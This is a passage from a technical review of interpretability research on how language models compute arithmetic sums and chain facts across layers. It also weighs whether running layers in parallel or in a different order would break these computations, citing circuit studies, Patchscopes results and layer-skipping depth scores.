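Two findings about the MLPs support these stages. MLP neurons up to layer 18 respond mainly to the two original numbers, while those from layer 19 on respond mainly to the sum. The earlier MLPs also affect the answer mostly through later layers, while the later MLPs affect it more directly.

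Combining two positions on a circle requires a product of terms from both numbers, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

As with memorised products, some part of the model has to receive both numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities of this sort but could not isolate the calculation. They also found that the representation of the sum matters less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they tested, so Llama's stages may differ from GPT-J's.

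*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later identified a more compact mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, consisting of 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18 that add numbers across several kinds of question. The neurons form separate groups, one for each circle. To add 6 and 8, the model simultaneously finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4 (Goodfire, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*). The groups are in the same layer, so running layers in parallel can't separate them. It can only deprive them of their input or change what happens to their output.

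The same neurons help the model work out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Because the conversions come before and after the addition, a question about months should need more sequential steps than a typed sum. Goodfire confirmed the neurons' role by changing their output, which changed the month in the answer, but had to strengthen the signal to many times its natural size. The natural signal may therefore explain only part of the model's answer.

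### A rough size and a last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two paths. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these paths in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a substitute model that replaces the MLP neurons with units that are easier to interpret. One path approximates the sum. Units for "add something near 57" lead to units for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which lead to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the sum's last digit. A number ending in 9 activates units for "6 plus 9", which activate "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95.

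A model has to detect particular pairs of digits before it can detect their sum. A simple neuron adds separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it becomes active for both sums that equal 5, it must therefore also become active for at least one of the sums that don't. A model can avoid this by using separate neurons for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 that both write "the sum is 5" to the residual stream. One MLP can do this as soon as both numbers are present, so the path that computes the exact sum could be short.

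Lindsey and colleagues also found the same digit units active outside typed sums. In an academic citation, the model predicted the publication year 1995 partly by adding a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced the units for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, which shows that the model's information about the last digit can change independently of its information about the rest of the number.

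In another example, the model completes (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. Units for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but when the expression requires another operation, they also activate units that use 9 in the multiplication, so the two steps are composed serially. This is compatible with the finding of Mamidanna and colleagues that Llama needs no early work on A + B at the position of B, because Llama could still add A and B first at the last position and bring in C in a later layer.

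With this method, the researchers get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the substitute model reproduces the real one imperfectly. Three steps in their diagram don't necessarily correspond to three layers in Claude, so we can't infer much from it about how many layers could run in parallel.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) shows roughly where answers appear in another model, the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B, by converting each layer's output into its most probable tokens. For sums with larger numbers, a reasonable estimate of the answer's size appeared at layer 28, and the exact answer around layers 35 to 40. With numbers below 100, the exact answer appeared as early as layer 26.

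The estimate appears first, but the exact calculation may not use it, because the two could run on separate paths that finish at different times. Researchers could test this by replacing the estimate at layer 28 with one from another sum and checking whether the answer's last digit changes or only its size.

### Which steps need the layers in order

All these accounts contain some steps that could run side by side and others that could not.

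| Account | Steps that must follow one another | Steps that could run side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Mamidanna and colleagues | fetching the numbers, then computing | heads that fetch different numbers |
| Nikankin and colleagues | indirect rules, then the rules that use them | direct rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | fetching, combining, reading out | much of the work within each stage |
| Feucht and colleagues | converting a month, adding, converting back | sums on different circles |
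| Lindsey and colleagues | digit or size of the inputs, pair, sum | the rough path and the last-digit path |

Researchers disagree about whether models use a bag of rules or a trigonometric procedure, but the answer matters less here because in both cases the numbers have to reach the last position before the MLPs can combine them. Even a set of independent rules would tolerate losing the layer order only after that point.

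The deletion results of Nepal and colleagues support such a chain. They found that mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B depended most on layer 15 and the MLP of layer 18. Layer 15 is one of the two layers whose attention fetches the numbers, and the MLP of layer 18 contains the 28 neurons that add them. Three groups using different methods therefore identified the same layers. This is better evidence of serial composition than a low benchmark score, although none of the groups directly tested whether the neurons in layer 18 fail without the output of layer 15.

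Given this layout, running layers 15 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B in parallel should harm typed addition much more than running layers 17 to 20 in parallel, even though both blocks contain four layers and even if the updates keep their full strength. When layers 15 to 18 run in parallel, the adding neurons receive the residual stream from before layer 15, when the last position may hold little information about the numbers. Layers 19 and above receive the numbers, but by then the adding neurons have already run. When layers 17 to 20 run in parallel, both numbers are at the last position before the block begins.

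The size of the difference would also help decide between the accounts. If the 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the addition, accuracy should collapse when layers 15 to 18 run in parallel. If useful rules are spread over all the later layers, as Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, those layers could still produce many correct answers.

Running layers in random order should do less harm than running them in parallel. If layers 15 to 18 are shuffled, layer 18 comes after both 15 and 16 in a third of all orders, and those orders would preserve the chain. Reversing the layers would always break the chain because layer 18 would run first.

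In GPT-J, a narrow parallel block should do less damage than a wide one, wherever it falls, because each stage extends over several layers. If layers 17 to 21 run in parallel, the MLPs in layers 14 to 16 have already computed part of the sum, and those in layers 22 to 27 can still use it. A block from layer 9 to layer 27 would break the whole chain of stages. So if the model tolerates a narrow block, that would show that its steps are spread across layers, but not that they are independent.

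The damage from pairwise execution is harder to explain. In the version that Calvo González and colleagues scored on GSM8K, both layers' attention outputs reach both MLPs. Pairing layers 15 and 16 of a model like Llama 3 8B would therefore still give those MLPs all the numbers, and pairing 17 with 18 would still give the neurons that do the addition their required inputs. Yet running seven pairs ruined the GSM8K score of Qwen3 4B. That model may pass results between neighbouring layers more often than Llama does. Alternatively, the pairs may distort each calculation only slightly, and the errors may build up over a long solution. The known circuits for addition don't show which explanation is more likely.

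### Right size, wrong digits

The wrong products in the clothing problem are 2%, 4% and 13% too high. We would expect errors like these if parallel execution destroyed an exact path but spared a rough one. The first two products fit this explanation especially well because their correct whole-number parts, 49 and 67, round to the nearest ten as 50 and 70, which the model wrote. It could have copied the final .50 from the prices.

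The third product fits less well, because 126 would round to 130, not 142. The model may instead have written a 1 and then copied the price, 42. The 13% error is also not strong evidence that an estimate survived. Llama 2 writes one digit at a time, and any three-digit number that begins with 1 is between 21% below and 58% above the correct answer, so a correct first digit alone could produce an error this small.

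The total suggests a different failure. The sum of 50.50 and 142 is exactly 192.50, so the model seems to have added two of its products correctly and left out the third. This looks more like a number failing to reach the calculation than a loss of exact arithmetic, which would fit the finding that separate attention heads fetch separate numbers. GPT-NeoX-20B may fail in a similar way even when its layers are not rearranged. Baeumel and colleagues found that it solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers, and that in 62% of cases at most one of the numbers was ever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position.

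Other altered models also sometimes give answers of the wrong size. After a layer was deleted, one model gave 364 for 32 × 6, nearly twice the correct 192. And a rule-based model could give answers of the right size without having a path that estimates the answer. Suppose such a model, computing 226 − 68, lost only its rule for results ending in 8. Its rule for results from 150 to 165 would still narrow the answer to sixteen candidates, all close to the correct 158.

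Intact models also get single digits wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of four to eight numbers and found that about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. They attribute this to models representing numbers digit by digit. Each product in the clothing problem has at least two wrong digits, but three multiplications by another model are too few for a comparison.

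In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of an answer by altering one group. If the groups exchange only carries, and do so between layers, running the layers in parallel should lose those carries and make answers exactly 10 or 100 too low. None of the clothing products is too low by exactly 10 or 100.

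Even intact models handle carries poorly. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that models use only the next digit position to predict a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units, two places away. The method works fairly well for two numbers but fails for sums of more than two. The clothing problem, which adds three products, is therefore a poor way to isolate the effects of parallel execution.

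The idea that an exact path breaks while a rough one survives is an inference from a few published errors, only two of which clearly support it. Testing it would require thousands of wrong answers. Researchers could give Llama 3.1 8B typed sums whose answers fit in one token, run layers 15 to 18 in parallel with their updates summed, and record the size and last digit of each wrong answer. They would need the same data for the intact model, for the model with layers 17 to 20 in parallel, and for the model with enough added noise to lower accuracy by the same amount.

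| Cause of the error | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Exact path lost, rough path intact | close to the correct sum, with the last digit right about 10% of the time |
| Rough path lost, exact path intact | far from the correct sum, with the last digit usually right |
| One number missing | equal to the other number, or to the sum of those that remain |
| Carry lost | exactly 10 or 100 too low |

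Most of the detailed evidence concerns addition, so multiplication would need its own test. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

Researchers could also test whether missing input causes the errors. Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama 3 models solved in one format, such as symbols, but not in another, such as words. They copied the activity of the arithmetic neurons common to all formats from the successful run into the failed one, and this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. But the copied activity may already contain the answer, so this result doesn't show why the neurons failed to compute it. A stricter test would restore only the input, by giving layer 18 the attention outputs of layers 15 and 16 while everything else in the block stayed parallel. If the model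 then added correctly, the neurons that do the addition must have been missing the numbers to add.

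## Questions that chain several facts

A question that chains stored facts can test serial composition without any arithmetic. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must combine the fact that John Lennon performed the song with the fact that Yoko Ono was his wife. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon, the answer to the first hop, is its bridge entity. The question doesn't name him, so a model that answers immediately has to identify him within a single pass through its layers.

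The second lookup needs the result of the first as its input. Suppose layer 9 writes "Lennon" at the position of the song title, attention in layer 13 copies it to the last position, and layer 16 responds to "Lennon" and "spouse" together by adding "Yoko Ono". If layers 9 to 16 run in parallel, layer 16 receives "spouse" but not "Lennon". The block's output contains "Lennon", but layer 16 has already run, so the model can answer only if later layers also store the marriage.

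The model might also answer without first identifying Lennon. Texts about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so training could link the song to her directly, and a single lookup would then be enough. How much parallel execution harms two-hop questions should depend on whether the model uses one lookup or two.

### Signs that the first hop comes first

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they converted the vector at the end of the song title into token probabilities and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more probable than when the title was "Thriller". The corresponding name was more probable for 71% of prompts in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared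 with 50% by chance.

For the second hop, the researchers pushed the vector in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more probable, then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so 64% of the time in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, again compared with 50%. All these figures come from the layer with the highest rate, so the evidence for the second hop is fairly weak. It was much stronger for some kinds of question, such as naming the president of a country identified by its national anthem.

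Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a clearer sequence in six models. They used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one prompt into another so that the model describes what the vector represents. For questions the models answered correctly, this method recovered the bridge entity from vectors at the end of the song title (or its equivalent) in 46–75% of cases, and the answer from vectors at the last position in 71–86%. The table shows the average layer at which each first appeared.

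| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the title | Answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On average, the bridge entity appeared first in all six models. Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing from the title to the last position, partly by blocking attention between them. In Llama 2 7B, they first detected this transfer around layer 13, between the two hops.

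### Feeding a late result back into an early layer

Models often fail a two-hop question even when they can answer each hop separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers don't store the fact needed for the second. They tested this by recording a vector from a later layer, running the question again, and inserting the vector at the same token position in an earlier layer. For example, moving a vector from layer 20 to layer 10 lets the layers after 10 process it a second time. This method, called back-patching, has the opposite effect of parallel execution because it gives the computation more sequential steps.

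Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The figures are therefore upper limits on what any fixed choice of layers could achieve. Some repairs may also be luck, because a model that has stored both facts may already assign the right answer a high probability, and almost any disturbance could make it the top answer. Inserting the same number of vectors from unrelated questions would show how often that happens.

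In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou also place many failures at the late stage where the model extracts the attribute the question asks for. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), multi-hop accuracy improved substantially when lower layers could reuse information from higher layers at other positions.

### Changing the bridge entity

The order in which entities appear doesn't prove that the model uses one to find the next. Changing the bridge entity is a stronger test.

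In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions but at most 9% of new two-hop questions. It answered nearly all the new ones after training for about 50 times as long, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. In the final model, the lower layers found the bridge entity, which links the two facts, by layer 5, and the upper layers used it to find the answer.

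Early in training, the bridge entity was readable at layer 5, but replacing it there had little effect on the answer. The model had most likely memorised the answer to each training question as a whole. Its accuracy on those questions was nearly perfect before and after it learned to chain the facts, so we can't tell from a high score which method a model uses.

Chaining also requires the model to store some facts twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers, where the second hop takes place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a similar model and found that it could use a fact for the second hop only if its training questions had used the fact that way. They also replaced the bridge entity's vector with the same entity's vector from a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly more often despite this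 swap, whereas random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn to chain facts in this way.

The best evidence for large pretrained models comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi took questions containing a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, and replaced the vector at the end of the description with the model's own vector for the right country. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, this worked between layers 2 and 10 but failed in late layers. Across this model and Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% they reached when the question named the country. The second hop therefore has to receive the bridge entity, here the country, early enough. The second hop then continues through many layers, since blocking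 attention to the bridge entity in Qwen2.5 did little harm only from layer 24 on.

Shi also tested models fine-tuned on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship. These models could state the new fact but usually couldn't answer questions that built on it. Inserting the vector for the new country raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to about 54%, while inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The improvement therefore depends on which entity the vector represents and isn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

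*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports similar but less precise control in models that also take images as input. When a model was shown a picture of the Canadian flag, editing the components related to the country changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". In another example, changing Denmark to Jamaica made the model give Singapore's airport code instead of Kingston's.

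### When the answer appears before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* tests the hop-by-hop account by applying Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE data set. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and one fact at a time. It compares the layer where the first bridge entity becomes readable, at the position of the question's subject, with the layer where the final answer becomes readable, at the last position.

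| Hops | Questions compared | Answer readable earlier | Answer readable no later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 80% |

These rates are for Llama 3 8B only and exclude every question in which either entity was never readable. That removes more than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions the model answered correctly.

The averages are less striking. In Llama, the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. When the researchers discarded the 90% of Patchscopes outputs least similar to the question, the gap shrank to 0.2 layers under one version of the filter and 0.8 under another. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first, at layer 4.6 compared with 10.1 for the answer, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average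 for every number of hops.

*Layer-Order Inversion* explains this by extending the stages that Geva and colleagues found for single facts. Early MLPs may recall the final answer before every hop is finished and before attention selects what the question asks for. The last position can draw on the whole question, so a likely answer can appear there early. On this view, the hop-by-hop sequence is only the most common way to reach the answer, and back-patching works because it strengthens the early recall.

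To test whether the early answer affects the final one, the researchers disrupted the model's activity at different positions. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few positions did more harm than disrupting the subject's position, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, disrupting the last positions did much less harm than disrupting the subject's position. This weakens the case against hop-by-hop reasoning, because the high inversion rates come from Llama, where the early answer seems to matter least.

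### Readable does not mean used

Several of these results show that we can infer little from the layer at which an entity becomes readable. In the 7B model that Yang and colleagues tested, the evidence for the first hop was strongest in the last layer, so no later layer could use it. In the small grokking model, the bridge entity was readable long before it affected the answer.

Patchscopes failed to find the bridge entity at its usual position in 25–54% of the questions that Biran and colleagues' models answered correctly. The models may have used a form of the entity that Patchscopes couldn't translate, or they may have answered without it.

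Early layers are especially hard to interpret. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that vectors from these layers can produce almost random text, which may name a common country or city by chance. The researchers repeated the procedure three times for each question, and one chance match is enough to make an entity seem to appear several layers too early. Their filters should remove some of these matches, but an output that looks relevant may still be a coincidence.

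Even if the answer appears early, the model may later work it out again through the bridge entity. Researchers could test this by swapping the bridge entity for another one once the answer is readable at the last position. If "Yoko Ono" is already readable and replacing Lennon with Barack Obama still changes the output to "Michelle Obama", the model was relying on the bridge entity rather than its early guess.

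### How well models answer without writing out steps

Recent commercial models can chain two or three facts without writing out the steps, though not reliably. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. These results are from January 2026, so newer models may do better.

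| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 10% | 4% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt made it start its answer immediately and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could still have raised its scores.

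Greenblatt also compared looking up several facts with chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86% when asked to add two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 36% and 7%. A model can look up the two facts in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. Both models presumably know the periodic table, so the extra step is a more likely cause of the drop than not knowing the elements.

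A lack of layers can't explain many of the models' failures, although *Opening the Black Box* describes depth as the main bottleneck for unwritten reasoning. The Gemini and Opus 4 scores in the table come from prompts with a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini's score fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions. The extra tokens give the model more positions to work with but don't add layers, so the longest possible chain within a pass stays the same. Another possible cause of the failures is a lookup that sometimes misses but succeeds when the model has more positions in which to attempt it.

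Facts in the prompt are easier to chain, at least for the strongest models. When Greenblatt supplied tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Tian and colleagues showed that, in theory, a model can chain such facts in fewer layers than there are hops. But smaller models still struggle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could follow one link in a text and then retrieve a birth year, where guessing scores 33%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

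Most parallel-layer experiments so far have used models of this smaller size. Such a model might score so low on two-hop questions that running its layers in parallel could not lower the score much further. Researchers would have to select questions that the intact model gets right.

### Excluding memorised associations

Testing only questions the model answers correctly makes shortcuts a bigger problem, because those questions will include ones whose answers it has memorised. A direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono needs no bridge entity, so it could still work when layers run in parallel and make serial composition look unnecessary.

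Biran and colleagues removed some of these questions by testing shortened versions. For example, they discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10–14% of the questions, depending on the model. The test can't detect whether a model has memorised the answer to the full question, as the small grokking model apparently did at first.

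Greenblatt instead chose facts that ordinary texts rarely connect, such as a composer's age at death and a Nobel Prize winner. He also made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. This makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule it out for every question.

Testing a model on invented facts rules out the possibility that it memorized the combined answer, because no training text could have contained it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models failed to chain two invented facts but could sometimes chain an invented fact with a real one. Researchers could therefore teach a model that an invented person was born in Lyon, then ask which country that person was born in. These results suggest that the model would often fail, but each correct answer would be good evidence of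 chaining.

For questions about real facts, the best check is to swap the bridge entity before rearranging any layers. A question belongs in the test only if replacing Lennon with another person makes the intact model name that person's spouse.

### What parallel layers should do to these questions

No published study seems to have tested this directly, so the predictions below are inferences from each account. They apply to a block of middle layers run in parallel, with each layer's update kept at full strength.

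| How the model finds the answer | Expected effect of parallel execution |
|---|---|
| One hop after another | chained questions lose much more than questions about the separate facts, especially if both hops fall inside the block |
| Early recall, then selection | chained and single-fact questions lose similar amounts if recall is complete before the block begins |
| Memorised association | chained questions lose about as much as a single fact |

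Accuracy on chained questions should be compared with accuracy on the separate facts, because errors compound here too. If the losses are independent, a model that keeps 90% of its accuracy on each of two facts would keep 81% on a question that chains them, even if order didn't matter. Only a larger loss would suggest that the model was failing to connect the facts.

If models take one hop after another, running layers in parallel should also harm performance more on longer chains. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use later layers to combine facts when questions have more hops, so this prediction is uncertain.

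The layer averages for Llama 2 7B suggest first comparing two blocks of eight layers. Running layers 9 to 16 in parallel would affect most of the typical sequence, from when the bridge entity appears to when the answer appears. Running layers 18 to 25 in parallel would usually leave that sequence intact. If order matters, the first change should harm two-hop questions much more than the second, even after correcting for the loss on single facts.

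Researchers could then add a vector for Lennon at the last position, just before the parallel block. The layers inside the block can't pass his name to one another, but each would now receive it directly. If the model answers "Yoko Ono", the missing bridge entity was probably the cause of the failure. Adding a vector for Barack Obama should instead produce "Michelle Obama". If it also produces "Yoko Ono", the repair doesn't depend on the bridge entity.

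## Whether harder problems use more layers in sequence

If a model solves problems in steps, with later layers building on earlier results, a problem with more steps should need more layers in sequence. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern mainly in mathematics, the domain most sensitive to changes in a model's layers, and found no sign of it. Models used their later layers no more on hard problems than on easy ones, and layers in the second half depended little on one another.

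These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that harder problems use more layers in sequence. Most come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and from ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems. The researchers repeated the main tests on other sizes of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen3 models.

### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

To measure how much one layer depends on another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with a layer skipped. They then compared what each later layer l added to the residual stream in the two runs:

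‖fₗ(hₗ) − fₗ(h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖fₗ(hₗ)‖

Here h̄ₗ is the stream in the run with the skipped layer, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The ratio is 0 if layer l adds exactly what it normally adds, and 1 if the change is as large as the normal update. The researchers kept the highest value across all tokens and prompts to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally.

For two neighbouring layers, the numerator of this fraction is the length of f₂(h + f₁(h)) − f₂(h), which is the term that parallel execution removes. Skipping the first layer therefore measures how much the second layer's output would change if the two ran in parallel.

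Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B substantially changed many of the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less, though it affected the model's output about as much. The late layers seem to contribute to the answer separately, like lookups whose results are added together.

In a second version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The model apparently doesn't reuse the results of most second-half layers when it writes later tokens. Qwen3 32B was a partial exception. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from previous tokens, but from around layer 40 of 64 the model began to use all of those results.

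A layer can lose something important even when the ratio is small, because the ratio covers the whole update, a vector of several thousand numbers. If the part that carries a digit makes up a fifth of the update's length, losing the digit completely gives a ratio of only 0.2. Later updates are also small compared with the stream they join, so removing one barely changes the stream's direction and leaves most of the next layer's input the same.

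A layer can also strongly affect the answer without any later layer using its output. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found single attention heads in the last layer of Qwen3 8B whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points. No layer comes after that one to build on its output.

### Erasing a token partway through

Csordás and colleagues also tested how deep into its layers a model still uses each part of a question. After a given layer, they replaced one token's vector with an average vector from GSM8K problems and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had already used the information it needed from that position.

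In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in a short arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the model, and none mattered much after that. If the model worked through the operations one layer after another, the later numbers should matter for more layers than the earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the model does not compose the steps. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question, but the question's tokens again mattered little in the second half of the model. In the Qwen3 models, the tokens mattered for more layers, but those for later steps did not matter for more layers than those for earlier steps.

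The arithmetic result has another explanation. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B brings the numbers to the last position in layers 15 and 16, the middle of its 32 layers. After those layers, erasing a number at its original position should have little effect, even if the last position adds two numbers in one layer and the third in a later one. The erasure test can therefore show when the model fetches the numbers, but not how many steps it takes afterwards.

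### Depth scores for easy and hard problems

To compare problems of different difficulty, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l, averaged over the later layers and measured only at later tokens. If only layers 10 and 20 had any effect, and layer 20 had three times the effect of layer 10, the score would be 17.5. If a model relied more on its later layers for hard problems, the score would be higher for those problems.

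The researchers used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score did not rise with difficulty or number of hops in any Llama or Qwen3 model they tested this way.

This is good evidence against a large shift towards later layers, but the score almost entirely misses calculations whose results the model writes out. If the upper layers compute 32 × 6 and the model writes "192", later tokens can get the result from the text. Skipping those layers at the earlier position would then have little effect on later tokens, so the calculation would hardly count towards the score. A difficult MATH problem may also consist of many calculations that are no harder than those in an easy one.

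### Comparing a small model with a large one

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that those with more layers tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for layer width. The extra layers might perform new computations, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps.

To test whether a larger model uses its extra layers for new computations, the researchers compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 14B model, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. If the extra layers did new computations, some of the large model's layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small one.

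The large model therefore seems to be a stretched version of the small one. But a serial computation can also be stretched, with several layers sharing a step that one layer performs in the small model. The prediction error also covers the whole residual stream, so a new intermediate result could be too small a part of the stream to noticeably affect the error. The comparison involves only one pair of models.

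### What training and design change

Models trained from scratch on arithmetic gave the opposite result, with later steps of a calculation using deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues trained these small models, of about 244 million parameters, on problems from the DeepMind Math dataset. The pattern appeared in all of them, both the standard transformers and those using MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly so that an operation learned at one depth is also available at another.

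The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, so they didn't have to use capacity to guess the next question. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, this change raised accuracy from 41% to 48% for the standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT. The evidence about depth is more limited than these scores because it comes from inspecting erasure results for four problems.

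The training examples gave each answer straight after the question, with no written working. The models therefore had to do any extra steps mostly internally, which may be why they learned to use more layers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problems had much less effect, increasing the use of later layers mainly for the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Training can also affect how much a language model uses its depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE than an ordinary model of the same size. The better of the two growing methods raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, while scores on factual questions hardly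 changed. But these models were also less affected when the researchers swapped whole blocks of layers, so greater use of depth doesn't always make a model more sensitive to layer order.

Late layers depend weakly on each other partly because of the standard residual stream. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten transformer designs with about 400 million parameters each and applied the layer-skipping test to 32-layer versions. In the standard design, about 1% of layer pairs in the last three quarters of the model had a ratio above 0.45. In a design where each layer controls how much it takes from every earlier layer's output, 16% did. Swapping two late layers changed the model's prediction error by more than 15% for 8% of pairs in the standard design and 46% of pairs in the second design. Csordás and colleagues' results therefore describe standard pretrained models,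 and other transformers may rely much more on layer order.

### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the search to 12 models based on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured effective depth in three ways. The first uses the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. This similarity is often negative in the lower layers, which suggests that they are erasing features, and turns positive higher up, as layers strengthen features already in the stream. By this measure, the effective depth is the layer where the sign changes. The other two measures convert the stream into token probabilities and find the layer where these begin to resemble the final prediction.

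The table gives the layer where the sign changes for some of the models. The distilled models learned from long written solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, distilled | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
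| Qwen 2.5 32B, distilled | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

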